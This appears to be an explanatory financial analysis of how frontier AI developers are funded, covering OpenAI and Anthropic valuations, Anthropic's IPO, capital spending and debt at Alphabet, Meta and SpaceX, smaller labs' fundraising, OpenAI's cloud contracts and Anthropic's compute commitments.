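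The comparison still isn't quite fair, because the two revenue figures cover different periods. Anthropic's is a whole quarter's revenue multiplied by four, while OpenAI's is its pace at the end of the quarter, and these differ widely for a company growing quickly. Deutscher describes the $50 billion as a 77% increase on the year before, but growth within the quarter, which Faisal puts at more than 70% "in the third quarter", fits the other figures much better. An annual increase of 77% would put OpenAI at about $28 billion in September 2025, when its run-rate had been only $13 billion a month earlier. Growth within the quarter also fits the account by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of a slow first half followed by a recovery after June.

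On that reading, OpenAI started the quarter at about $29 billion and finished at $50 billion, for an average of roughly $40 billion. If its partner sales grew in proportion, the gross equivalent is about $56 billion and the multiple is 1,250/56, or 22, the same as Anthropic's. This rough estimate rests on two assumptions, but it is the closest match of method and period possible with the published figures. It suggests that investors valued a dollar of either company's sales about equally in November, and that most of the apparent differences came from the accounting.

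Revenue forecasts can also make comparisons misleading, so a valuation multiple means very little unless the writer says which revenue figure it uses. OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to Faisal. The same $1.25 trillion valuation is 36 times the 2026 forecast and 12 times the 2027 forecast.

### Which company investors value more highly

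OpenAI's valuation was almost five times Anthropic's in March 2025 and still more than twice Anthropic's a year later. Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time with its Series H on 28 May 2026, as Fortune (2026) noted. Anthropic was ahead whether the comparison uses pre-money or post-money valuations, because even its pre-money valuation of $900 billion was above OpenAI's post-money valuation of $852 billion.

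The order by valuation then changed twice in November. OpenAI's valuation of $1.25 trillion on 6 November put it back ahead of Anthropic, which was valued at $965 billion. Twelve days later, Anthropic's IPO price valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026).

OpenAI's brief lead was probably an illusion, since it came from comparing OpenAI's November price with Anthropic's from May. Few people in early November can have thought that Anthropic was still worth exactly what it had been in May. In early September, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket gave Anthropic about a 60% chance of ending its first trading day at $2 trillion or more. But Deutscher relays a report that several of Anthropic's own investors thought $1.5 trillion unrealistic, and that one had suggested something closer to $1 trillion.

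Since the listing, anyone can check Anthropic's value daily. A share price of $83 and a market value of $1.5 trillion imply about 18 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes the company's value by about $18 billion. The result may not be directly comparable with private valuations, which usually include staff options that press figures for market value may leave out.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and reached $114.99, briefly valuing the company at over $2 trillion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). They closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The following week they fell as low as $73.85, and on 30 November they closed at $106.45 (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026).

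Anthropic's value fell to about $1.33 trillion and then recovered to $1.92 trillion. Even at its lowest, it was above OpenAI's latest private valuation. During the recovery, Anthropic's multiple of revenue rose from about 20 to 28, although the revenue figure used here did not change. That increase is larger than the change between Series G and Series H, so a multiple based on a share price needs a date.

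None of this movement changed what Anthropic received from the public offering, which was $83 a share, less fees. A higher price would, however, let it raise more next time while selling fewer shares. The price also reflects trading in only a small part of the company, because the offering covered about 6% of the shares and insiders usually have to wait months before they can sell theirs.

OpenAI's valuation looks steadier mainly because nobody publishes a daily price for it. Some of the same investors set both companies' prices. Coatue and T. Rowe Price bought into Anthropic's Series H before joining OpenAI's first closing, which DoNews' *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (2026) describes, citing Bloomberg. Other investors have been harder to persuade. The *Financial Times* reported on 1 December that OpenAI had still secured about $11 billion and had given investors more time to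 commit. That was less than the $15 billion 24/7 Wall St. had relayed in mid-November.

One financial adviser told the newspaper that no wealthy client had shown interest, and two investors thought OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless the mood improved. OpenAI answered that its business revenue had doubled and that it had nearly 100 million paying customers. Both may be right, since a company can grow quickly and still ask too much for its shares. But OpenAI had found buyers for only about half of what it wanted to sell at a $1.25 trillion valuation, whereas Anthropic sold every share it offered at $83, including the underwriters' extra shares.

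## How to bring Google, Meta, SpaceX and smaller developers into the comparison

OpenAI and Anthropic dominate lists of funding rounds partly because their richest competitors don't hold them. Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta pay for AI mainly with money from their older businesses, and SpaceX can spend money it raised as a rocket company.

We can compare all these companies by adding up each one's operating cash flow and the money it raised from new shares and new debt over the same year. Operating cash flow is what a business takes in from customers minus what it pays to run itself. We then compare the total with capital spending, which is spending on long-lasting things such as buildings and chips. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital spending. When it is negative, the company has to use its savings or raise money elsewhere.

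### Alphabet: earnings first, then shares and debt

Alphabet's capital spending was about $31 billion in 2022 and $91 billion in 2025. In February 2026, the company forecast $175 billion to $185 billion for the year (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It has since raised the forecast twice, and Futurum Group's *Alphabet Q2 FY 2026* gives the July figure as $195 billion to $205 billion.

Alphabet has so far paid for nearly all of its capital spending with cash from its businesses. In the first nine months of 2026, its operating cash flow was $127.1 billion, or 96% of its $132.0 billion in capital spending. The spending total is the sum of the quarterly figures in Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. The position got worse during the year, and in the third quarter Alphabet's capital spending was $51.4 billion while its operating cash flow was only $42.3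 billion.

Part of that shortfall comes from AI hardware that Alphabet doesn't count as capital spending. Google now sells complete systems built around its own chips, and unsold products count as inventory, which reduces operating cash flow. Alphabet put $11.0 billion of cash into inventory in nine months. It hasn't explained the increase, but the chip systems are the likely cause.

Alphabet began raising large sums from outside well before its cash ran short. Alphabet (2026) announced $80 billion of share sales on 1 June, and strong demand raised the expected total to about $85 billion within days. The sales had three parts:

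- About $35 billion from a public offering through banks. Roughly half was ordinary shares and half was preferred shares that turn into ordinary shares in 2029.
- $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, the investment company that Warren Buffett built, at about $350 a share.
- Up to $40 billion from an "at-the-market" programme, in which banks sell new shares gradually at the going price.

As with OpenAI's spring round, the first check is to find out who has signed. Only about $45 billion of Alphabet's total had buyers in June, because the at-the-market sales were not due to start until the third quarter. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, describes the whole sum as money raised that month.

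Alphabet also expected to use about $30 billion from its at-the-market share sales to cover taxes on employees' stock awards. If an employee is due 100 shares worth $350 each and owes 40% in tax, Alphabet hands over 60 shares and pays the $14,000 tax in cash. It then sells 40 new shares to the public to recover the $14,000. Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* calls this an administrative change and puts the figure that matters to investors at $50 billion. Alphabet later increased the public offering, which brings the equivalent figure to $55 billion.

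The adjustment also matters for the yearly scale because companies record these tax payments separately from operating cash flow. Adding money from share sales to operating cash flow without subtracting the taxes would overstate what is left for AI. It is safest to leave out the $12.4 billion of shares that Alphabet sold in the third quarter.

Alphabet has been borrowing too, issuing more than $85 billion of debt in six currencies in the year to June. Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026) shows that it issued about $20 billion of this after the end of March and that its total debt was just over $100 billion. It issued another $28.7 billion of notes between July and September.

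From April to September, Alphabet raised at least $94 billion from new shares and debt, not counting the at-the-market sales. Its free cash flow over those six months was about minus $15 billion. Because the company raised about six times that shortfall, Luke Lango, an independent analyst whom Gerut quotes, isn't quite right about 2026 so far when he writes in a note after the results that Alphabet was now building with "shareholders' money instead of its own cash". Most of the new money looks like preparation for larger bills. Alphabet has to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last quarter to meet its own forecast, and it has said that 2027 spending will be significantly higher. Gerut gives $300 billion for 2027 without saying whose estimate it is.

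Like Anthropic, Alphabet has promised to spend much more than it currently does. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's latest quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments running past 2031. That is more than Anthropic's $900.9 billion, but only about six years of Alphabet's operating cash flow. Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, before subtracting any costs.

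### How much of Alphabet's budget goes to frontier models

Alphabet doesn't publish a figure for Gemini. The best clue comes from its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, who told investors in March that half or slightly more of the company's machine-learning compute in 2026 would go to its cloud business (Alphabet, 2026). The rest has to be shared among Search, YouTube, its other products and Google DeepMind, which trains Gemini.

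Alphabet is buying equipment that will last for years, while OpenAI mostly pays for the use of equipment during the year, so half of Alphabet's $200 billion isn't directly comparable with the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Epoch AI's yearly rates, $240 million for each billion dollars of servers and $130 million for each billion of buildings, make the two easier to compare.

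Ashkenazi said that about 60% of Alphabet's infrastructure spending in 2025 went on chips and 40% on data centres and networking. At that split, each billion dollars of capital spending costs about $196 million a year. Alphabet will have spent roughly $340 billion from 2024 to 2026, which at that rate costs $67 billion a year. If slightly over half of that annual cost is for serving cloud customers, about $30 billion a year is for everything else.

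This estimate is rough because it counts equipment bought late in 2026 as if it had run all year and leaves out older machines and electricity, while OpenAI's $50 billion also has to cover the electricity and profits of the companies it rents from. Still, the compute Google keeps for its own products and research probably costs about as much as OpenAI's, or less, even though Alphabet's capital spending is four times OpenAI's compute bill.

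The cloud half also supports frontier AI. Some of it runs Gemini for paying customers, and some goes to rival developers such as Anthropic. Training Gemini takes an unknown share of the other half. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July that the company had put a lot of compute into Gemini 4, but he gave no amount.

### Meta and the Hyperion data centre

Meta could have paid for its AI in 2025 without outside funding. Its operating cash flow was $115.8 billion, almost $44 billion more than its capital spending of $72.2 billion. Yet it sold $30 billion of bonds that October. Its January 2026 forecast helps explain why. Meta expected capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, and the top of that range exceeds its operating cash flow for 2025.

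Capital spending also leaves out most of the cost of Hyperion, a very large data centre Meta is building in Louisiana. In October 2025 Meta set up a joint venture to own it, keeping a 20% stake and leaving the rest to funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. The venture expected to spend about $27 billion on the buildings and their power and cooling equipment, and raised much of the money by selling bonds to investors such as Pimco.

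Meta rents the site from the venture on an initial four-year lease, which it can choose to extend. Bond investors would not normally lend against a building whose only tenant might leave so soon, so Meta gave the venture a guarantee. If Meta leaves within the first 16 years of operation and the site is then worth less than an agreed amount, Meta has to pay the difference, up to a limit.

The debt belongs to the venture, so it doesn't appear as borrowing in Meta's accounts, although Meta bears much of the risk. A comparison of developers should therefore include Hyperion in Meta's total. The chips inside it are a separate cost.

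Meta's spending on frontier models is even harder to estimate than Google's. Meta uses similar chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and it doesn't publish how much it spends on each use. That work brings in most of its revenue, so training new models could take well under half of its budget.

### How SpaceX came to fund xAI

Elon Musk's xAI at first raised money the same way as OpenAI and Anthropic. It sold $6 billion of shares in the spring of 2024 and another $6 billion that December. It added $10 billion in July 2025, half of it debt, and $20 billion in January 2026. These four sums total $42 billion in less than two years.

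SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares in February 2026. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. The merger brought in no new cash, but xAI's debts became part of a group with an established rocket and satellite business, and SpaceX could raise money for the rocket, satellite and AI businesses together.

SpaceX raised money by listing its shares later in the year. Anthropic's $81.3 billion listing in November set the record, so SpaceX must have raised less than that. It would be wrong to count all of the money as AI funding, because shareholders are also paying for rockets and satellites.

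SpaceX now rents computing capacity to Anthropic and to Google, a direct competitor. CBINEWS's *Alphabet再上调AI基建支出，股价盘后下跌* (2026) gives Google's price as $920 million a month, or about $11 billion a year.

Google says it uses other companies' compute because demand exceeds its own capacity. Ashkenazi told analysts in July that Google would use more of it while building its own, and that this would reduce profit margins for a while. Pichai argued that the temporarily higher costs would pay off over the life of the customers' contracts.

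SpaceX probably rents out chips because idle ones cost almost as much as busy ones. They lose value every month, and interest is still due on any loan used to buy them. If xAI's own models don't attract enough users to fill its data centres, renting to a competitor is better than leaving them empty. A full quarter at Google's price would bring in $2.8 billion, which is large compared with SpaceX's AI revenue of $7.6 billion in the third quarter. But the deal lets a competitor serve more customers and leaves SpaceX with less capacity for its own models until the contract ends.

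Alphabet also owns part of SpaceX, so Google's rent goes to a competitor in which its own shareholders have an interest. Lango attributed the $8.7 billion paper loss on Alphabet's investments in the third quarter to that stake. The rent doesn't count as capital spending, so a comparison of capital spending alone leaves it out.

### Developers with far less money

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* treated Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google as the main contenders in June 2026. Other developers also train large models, but with a small fraction of the money. These are some of the main sums they had raised by the end of January 2026.

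| Developer | Sum and date | Where the money came from |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral (France) | €1.7 billion, September 2025 | Mostly ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines |
| Safe Superintelligence (US and Israel) | $2 billion, April 2025 | Venture capital firms |
| Thinking Machines Lab (US) | $2 billion, July 2025 | Venture capital, led by Andreessen Horowitz |
| DeepSeek (China) | No outside round announced | High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund |
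| Moonshot (China) | $500 million, around the end of 2025 | Venture capital and Chinese technology companies |
| Zhipu (China) | About $560 million, January 2026 | Hong Kong listing |
| MiniMax (China) | About $620 million, January 2026 | Hong Kong listing |

Alphabet's capital spending averaged $560 million a day in the third quarter of 2026. The proceeds of Zhipu's listing would have covered one day of that spending, and all the sums in the table together would have covered two weeks.

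The American start-ups raised money on their founders' reputations. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion and Thinking Machines Lab at $12 billion before either company had a significant product. Since neither needed to serve millions of users, they could spend more of their money on research.

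Mistral's largest investor, ASML, is an industrial company rather than a cloud provider. It invested €1.3 billion for about 11% of Mistral. Neither Mistral nor OpenAI can pay suppliers with the stakes its investors hold, but ASML has no data centres to fill, so it has less reason to tie Mistral to a particular cloud.

DeepSeek is like a very small Google in that a profitable business in another field, High-Flyer, paid for its chips. High-Flyer doesn't publish accounts as Alphabet does, so outsiders can't work out how much DeepSeek has to spend, and they can't infer it from the lack of a funding round.

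Zhipu and MiniMax went public much earlier in their growth than Anthropic did. Zhipu had also taken money from investment funds backed by Chinese cities, including Hangzhou and Zhuhai. Such funds often aim to support local jobs and industry as well as make a profit, so they may keep investing when private investors would stop. Besides needing money, the Chinese developers face American export controls that have limited which chips they can buy.

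### One year on one scale

These figures are in billions of dollars. Alphabet's 2026 operating cash flow is an estimate based on a fourth quarter equal to the third. Meta's figures are for 2025, and its more recent spending is probably higher.

| Company | Operating cash flow | New shares | New debt | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, 2026 | About 170 | 45, without the at-the-market sales | At least 49 | 195 to 205 of capital spending |
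| Meta, 2025 | 116 | None | 30, plus Hyperion | 72 of capital spending |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Probably small | 187 | Not included | 71 of obligations due in the year from October |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Probably negative | At least 121 | Not included | About 50 on compute |

Alphabet had at least $264 billion available, more than anyone else. But Anthropic's share sales alone came to 70% of that and slightly exceeded Alphabet's operating cash flow over the twelve months to September. A developer without a profitable older business can therefore match one of the richest companies in the world for a year, if investors are keen enough.

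It may not be able to do so every year. Alphabet's customers will pay again in 2027, but Anthropic can raise money by going public only once. A bad year for AI shares would leave Alphabet with most of its money and OpenAI with very little. Alphabet is also exposed to the market, though, because its own shares fell more than 11% after the October results, which makes any further share sale more expensive. Gerut quotes a fund manager who blamed slower growth in Search, while Lango blamed how the company was paying for AI.

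The rows also can't be added, because the total would count some money more than once. When Alphabet buys Anthropic shares, the same dollars count once as money available to Alphabet and again as money Anthropic has raised. If Anthropic then uses those dollars to rent Google's chips, the money returns to Alphabet as operating cash flow and counts a third time.

Equal sums also don't buy equal compute. Google designs its own chips and owns most of its data centres, so it avoids paying much of the supplier profit that OpenAI pays. Alphabet and Meta have to spend some of their money on Search, advertising and cloud customers, and neither publishes how much is left for training.

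## How to read a cloud partnership: OpenAI with Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon

A cloud company that invests in a developer usually also signs a commercial contract with it, and the contract can bring in far more than the shares cost. According to its latest annual report, Microsoft had put $11.9 billion into OpenAI by the end of June 2026 and recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the twelve months before that date. Microsoft spends much of that revenue on building and running data centres, so that part isn't profit, but the contract still needs as much attention as the investment. OpenAI has published no prospectus, so most of what outsiders know about its contracts comes from its suppliers.

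### The clauses to look for

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a competition regulator, demanded internal documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and described their deals in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in its summary *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, highlights shareholdings, revenue sharing, control and exclusivity rights, and required spending on the partner's cloud. The table breaks such terms into the seven clauses that matter most in OpenAI's contracts.

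| Clause | What it does | Which side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | The cloud company pays cash, or grants credits that work only on its own machines | The developer if cash, the cloud company if credits |
| Minimum purchase | The developer pays for a set amount of computing over a period | Mostly the cloud company, though the developer secures capacity |
| Exclusivity | The developer rents computing only from its partner, or sells its models only there | The cloud company |
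| Right of first refusal | The partner can match any rival's offer of new capacity | The cloud company |
| Revenue share | One side pays the other a percentage of its sales | Whoever receives it |
| Licence to the models | The cloud company can build the models into its own products | The cloud company |
| Resale rights | The cloud company can sell its customers access to the models | Both, unless the rights are exclusive |

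Exclusivity needs the closest reading because it can restrict what the developer buys or what it sells. If Alder, the hypothetical developer, has to rent all its computing from one cloud, other clouds lose a customer. If Alder can sell its models only through that cloud, customers of other clouds can't get them without switching. For OpenAI, most of the first restriction ended in January 2025 and the second ended in April 2026. News reports described each change as an end to exclusivity.

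A right of first refusal is weaker. If a rival cloud offers Alder capacity for $1 billion a year, Alder has to show the offer to its partner, which can either match it and take the contract or decline. Alder gets the capacity at the same price either way. But the clause can discourage competition even if the partner never uses it, because the rival may not bother to prepare another bid that the partner can match.

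A revenue share doesn't depend on profit. If Alder sells $500 million of services and owes its partner 20% of that revenue, it pays $100 million even in a year when it loses money. For a company growing as fast as OpenAI, the end date and any cap on total payments can matter more than the percentage.

### Microsoft and OpenAI from 2019 to 2026

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, nearly eight times what OpenAI's donors had contributed by then. In return, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal*, OpenAI ran its computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft had exclusive commercial access to OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses the models. OpenAI could now train much larger models, but it depended on one company for both computing and sales.

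In 2020 Microsoft added an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable language model. It invested again in March 2021, but neither company published the amount. Microsoft's accounts show that it has committed $13.0 billion in total. Subtracting the $1 billion from 2019 and about $10 billion from 2023 leaves roughly $2 billion for the 2021 investment and Microsoft's part in OpenAI's October 2024 round together. No major change of terms in 2021 is public, so that investment probably mainly gave OpenAI more money under the existing terms.

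Microsoft made the $10 billion investment in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Azure became the exclusive cloud for all of OpenAI's research and products. Microsoft gained most at this stage, because its exclusivity now covered a product in enormous demand. Its formal governance rights were still little more than an ordinary investor's protections, so its influence came mainly from the commercial contract.

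The $13 billion or more that press reports often give as Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is the amount it promised. Microsoft still had $1.1 billion left to pay in June 2026. Its accounts give a single total for what it has paid, without separating cash from cloud credits.

In January 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that a right of first refusal would replace its exclusivity on OpenAI's new capacity. Microsoft also let OpenAI build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. OpenAI gained more from this change, although in return it made a new Azure commitment that Microsoft described only as "large". Microsoft kept the rights that earned it money from OpenAI's success. DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft clarifies OpenAI relationship after Stargate megadeal* quotes Microsoft's statement that the revenue share, its access to OpenAI's technology and its exclusivity on the API would continue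 through 2030.

OpenAI then wanted Microsoft's support for turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. It had a strong reason to make concessions, since SoftBank's promised investment of up to $40 billion would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. Microsoft (2025) set out the bargain on 28 October:

- Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, worth about $135 billion at a valuation of $500 billion.
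- OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, about twenty times what Microsoft had paid in.
- Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now ran to 2032 and included models developed after artificial general intelligence (AGI).
- Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, so OpenAI could rent new capacity from anyone.
- OpenAI could sell ChatGPT and other products outside the API through any cloud, but API products stayed exclusive to Azure until AGI.

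The companies also agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's revenue share and API exclusivity both lasted until AGI, so OpenAI could no longer end them on its word alone. Microsoft came out ahead financially, while OpenAI got its restructuring and a free choice of suppliers.

The remaining restriction on API sales soon became a problem. OpenAI expanded its partnership with Amazon in February 2026, and Microsoft considered legal action, probably because of that restriction. Index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity* quotes an April memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, complained that the Microsoft partnership limited the company's reach among business customers.

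On 27 April, Microsoft (2026) announced terms that removed the restriction. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud, and Microsoft's licence, which still runs to 2032, is no longer exclusive. New products still launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need.

Under the April amendment, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, whether or not anyone develops AGI, but the total is capped. Index.vn gives OpenAI's rate as 20%. If that applies to all its revenue, OpenAI would owe $7 billion on the $35 billion it forecasts for 2026 and $21 billion on the $105 billion it forecasts for 2027, before any cap. The cap could therefore save OpenAI a great deal, but neither company has published it.

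PPC Land calls the end of Microsoft's own payments the most concrete financial change. OpenAI's new right to sell everywhere may be more valuable, because it affects all its future business sales. Investors seem to have thought the deal hurt Microsoft. Its shares fell about 3% on the news, while Amazon's and Alphabet's rose slightly, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

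Microsoft's stake in OpenAI had shrunk to about 25% by the end of June. OpenAI's spring round was expected to cut the stake from 27% to about 23% once investors had paid the full $122 billion, but by then they had paid only about $70 billion. Multiplying 27% by 730/800 gives 24.6%, which fits Microsoft's figure. The stake probably fell close to 23% by October, when nearly all the money had arrived.

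### The contracts with CoreWeave, Oracle and Amazon

OpenAI signed its first large contracts with other suppliers while Microsoft still had a right of first refusal. So Microsoft must have either declined to use that right or already permitted the contracts as extra research and training capacity.

CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out Nvidia chips, came first. In March 2025 it agreed to supply OpenAI with up to $11.9 billion of computing, followed by up to $4 billion more in May and up to $6.5 billion more in September. Together these make the $22.4 billion quoted in later reports.

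The Oracle contract is far larger, at about $300 billion over roughly five years starting in 2027, according to press reports in September 2025. 鲍 and 张 report in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元！公司仍直呼“算力非常不足* that OpenAI's agreements with Oracle now cover six gigawatts, most of it still in development. Such a contract adds little to OpenAI's computing supply in its first year or two, because Oracle has to build the data centres before it can rent them out.

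OpenAI signed its first contract with Amazon in November 2025, days after Microsoft's right of first refusal ended. It agreed to spend $38 billion over seven years. In February 2026 the two companies expanded the deal by $100 billion, to a total of $138 billion over eight years, which includes the original $38 billion. The average annual commitment rose from about $5 billion to about $17 billion.

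The expanded Amazon deal includes two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. This gives Amazon a large customer for a chip that competes with Nvidia's. OpenAI gets a second source of chips, but has to adapt its software to run on them.

These contracts and the $250 billion Azure order come to about $710 billion. Oracle accounts for 42% of the total, Azure for 35%, Amazon for 19% and CoreWeave for 3%. These shares are approximate because the total mixes different kinds of commitment and leaves out OpenAI's deal with Google. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that the Google deal was already in place before April.

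OpenAI's current computing looks much less evenly spread. Microsoft received $10 billion, about 11% of its revenue, from OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, according to the quarterly filing cited in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). OpenAI's revenue that quarter was also about $10 billion, so a 20% revenue share would account for $2 billion of the payment and Azure services for the other $8 billion.

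That is $32 billion a year, nearly two-thirds of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The comparison is rough because the $32 billion is four times the spending in a single quarter, which came late in a year of fast growth. Still, OpenAI's contracts have so far diversified its future supply of compute much more than its current supply. Its business with Microsoft has even grown since exclusivity ended, from an average of $6 billion a quarter in the year to June.

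### Stargate

On 21 January 2025, President Trump and the companies involved announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres for OpenAI over four years, at the White House. GeekWire reported that Microsoft made the plan possible by moving to a right of first refusal the same day. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, were to provide the equity, and lenders were expected to supply much of the rest. Microsoft was a technology partner but didn't put in equity.

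The $500 billion was therefore a spending target, and the four investors had not paid it into a common fund. Much of the construction has gone ahead under separate contracts, in which a company such as Oracle finances a site and OpenAI promises to rent it. Oracle expects net capital spending of about $70 billion in its current financial year, according to 鲍 and 张, and plans to raise about $40 billion from lenders and shareholders. That spending is for all its customers, but it shows that a supplier initially pays a large part of Stargate's cost.

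Stargate's $500 billion and Oracle's $300 billion also overlap, because the $500 billion is the cost of building data centres and the $300 billion is rent that repays the builder for some of them. If a landlord spends $5 billion on a building and a tenant promises $6 billion in rent, the project hasn't attracted $11 billion of investment.

The first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, has been running computing for OpenAI since 2025, but much of the rest is years away. SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed developer, is building sites for OpenAI in Ohio and Texas and reports a backlog of about $439 billion. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites SB Energy's draft prospectus, in which the company expects to record only about $1 billion of this as revenue within 24 months. A data centre normally earns rent once it is ready for use, so SB Energy's new sites are unlikely to provide much capacity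 before the second half of 2028.

SB Energy's financing is also uncertain. Cape Fear Advisors relays a September report that SB Energy had postponed its share sale because investors would not support the $50 billion valuation it wanted.

### Ceilings, minimums and suppliers' accounts

A ceiling is the most a developer might spend under a contract, and a minimum is the least it owes. If Alder signs a contract for "up to $1 billion" that obliges it to pay at least $300 million, the announcement will probably feature the $1 billion, but the supplier can count on only $300 million.

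The best check is whether the supplier includes the sum in its remaining performance obligations, which are contracted revenue it has yet to earn. Under American accounting rules, this figure excludes optional purchases. A company can define "backlog" or "total contract value" more loosely. In its prospectus, for example, SB Energy calls its $439 billion backlog "a hypothetical estimate based on management's assumptions".

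OpenAI's $250 billion Azure order passes this check. Microsoft's remaining performance obligations to business customers rose from $392 billion to $625 billion in the last quarter of 2025, and TechCrunch's *Microsoft gained $7.6 billion from OpenAI last quarter* reports that OpenAI accounted for 45% of the new total. That is about $281 billion, enough to include the full $250 billion and some earlier commitments. Microsoft hasn't published a schedule for the order. At the $32 billion annual rate estimated above, OpenAI would take almost eight years to use it up.

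| Supplier | Sum | Kind of figure | What the supplier's accounts add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $250 billion | Firm order, no published schedule | About $281 billion still due from OpenAI in December 2025 |
| Oracle | About $300 billion | Press report, minimum not public | $664 billion due from all customers in August 2026 |
| Amazon | $138 billion over eight years | Announced commitment, minimum not public | No separate figure for OpenAI |
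| CoreWeave | Up to $22.4 billion | Ceiling | Backlog of about $104 billion from all customers in June 2026 |

Oracle's accounts are consistent with the reported $300 billion contract but don't confirm it. In its last financial year, Oracle's remaining performance obligations grew by about $500 billion to $638 billion, an increase large enough to include a contract of that size as well as contracts with several other large customers.

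Microsoft discloses more about OpenAI than Oracle and Amazon do, mainly because its stake is large enough to make OpenAI a "related party". Accounting rules require a company to report its dealings with related parties. Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI* puts Amazon's stake at about 5%, which is probably too small to trigger the same requirement.

For other suppliers, a customer usually counts as major if it provides at least 10% of a year's revenue. Cape Fear Advisors points out that this test covers a single year, while the contracts run for five to twenty years. A supplier can therefore hold a very large contract for years before the customer counts as major, because the revenue starts only when the data centres open.

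The share prices of OpenAI's cloud partners can react to news about its finances long before the partners' accounts show any effect. On 8 October 2026, after the *Financial Times* published the lower figure for OpenAI's annualised revenue, CoreWeave's shares fell 8% and Oracle's 6%. Cape Fear Advisors searched both companies' filings for that day and the next and found no mention of OpenAI.

Microsoft's accounts also require care, because some of its gains from OpenAI involve no payment. The $7.6 billion in TechCrunch's headline was an accounting gain, mostly from the change in Microsoft's stake when OpenAI restructured. The $10 billion that Bishop reported was revenue, but a company can record revenue before it receives the cash. At the end of June 2026, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion, a quarter of the revenue Microsoft had recorded from it that year. The delay may be partly due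 to the October 2025 agreement, which spread OpenAI's revenue-share payments over a longer period.

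## How to add up compute commitments: Anthropic and its suppliers

Anthropic's prospectus describes its contracts in far more detail than anything OpenAI has published. The first version, filed on 26 October 2026, contained accounts to the end of June and left Anthropic's total commitments blank. An amendment on 2 November added third-quarter accounts and gave a total of $895.4 billion. On 10 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) raised the total to $900.9 billion. That version is the best one to use, and many articles written in October are out of date.

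Each figure below needs a date and a note of whether it is a minimum or a maximum. Most of the confusion over Anthropic's commitments comes from adding figures with different dates, adding minimums to maximums, or counting leases in one total but not in another.

### The suppliers in turn

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Main hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | TPUs, Google's own chips |
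| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Trainium, Amazon's own chip |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | Nvidia GPUs |

The minimum Anthropic must spend with Google was $114.5 billion in the October filing and rose by $6.8 billion within a week, as Rijo noted. If Anthropic spends less, it has to pay Google the difference, with some exceptions. Amazon's contract has the same rule.

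An earlier press report put the Google commitment at $200 billion over five years. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, does not call the filing a correction of that report, because the two figures may cover different agreements. Anthropic has agreed to buy more TPU capacity from several providers, including Google, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on prices and how much capacity arrives. Anthropic leaves this amount out of its table of obligations because it is an estimate, so the $900.9 billion should not include it.

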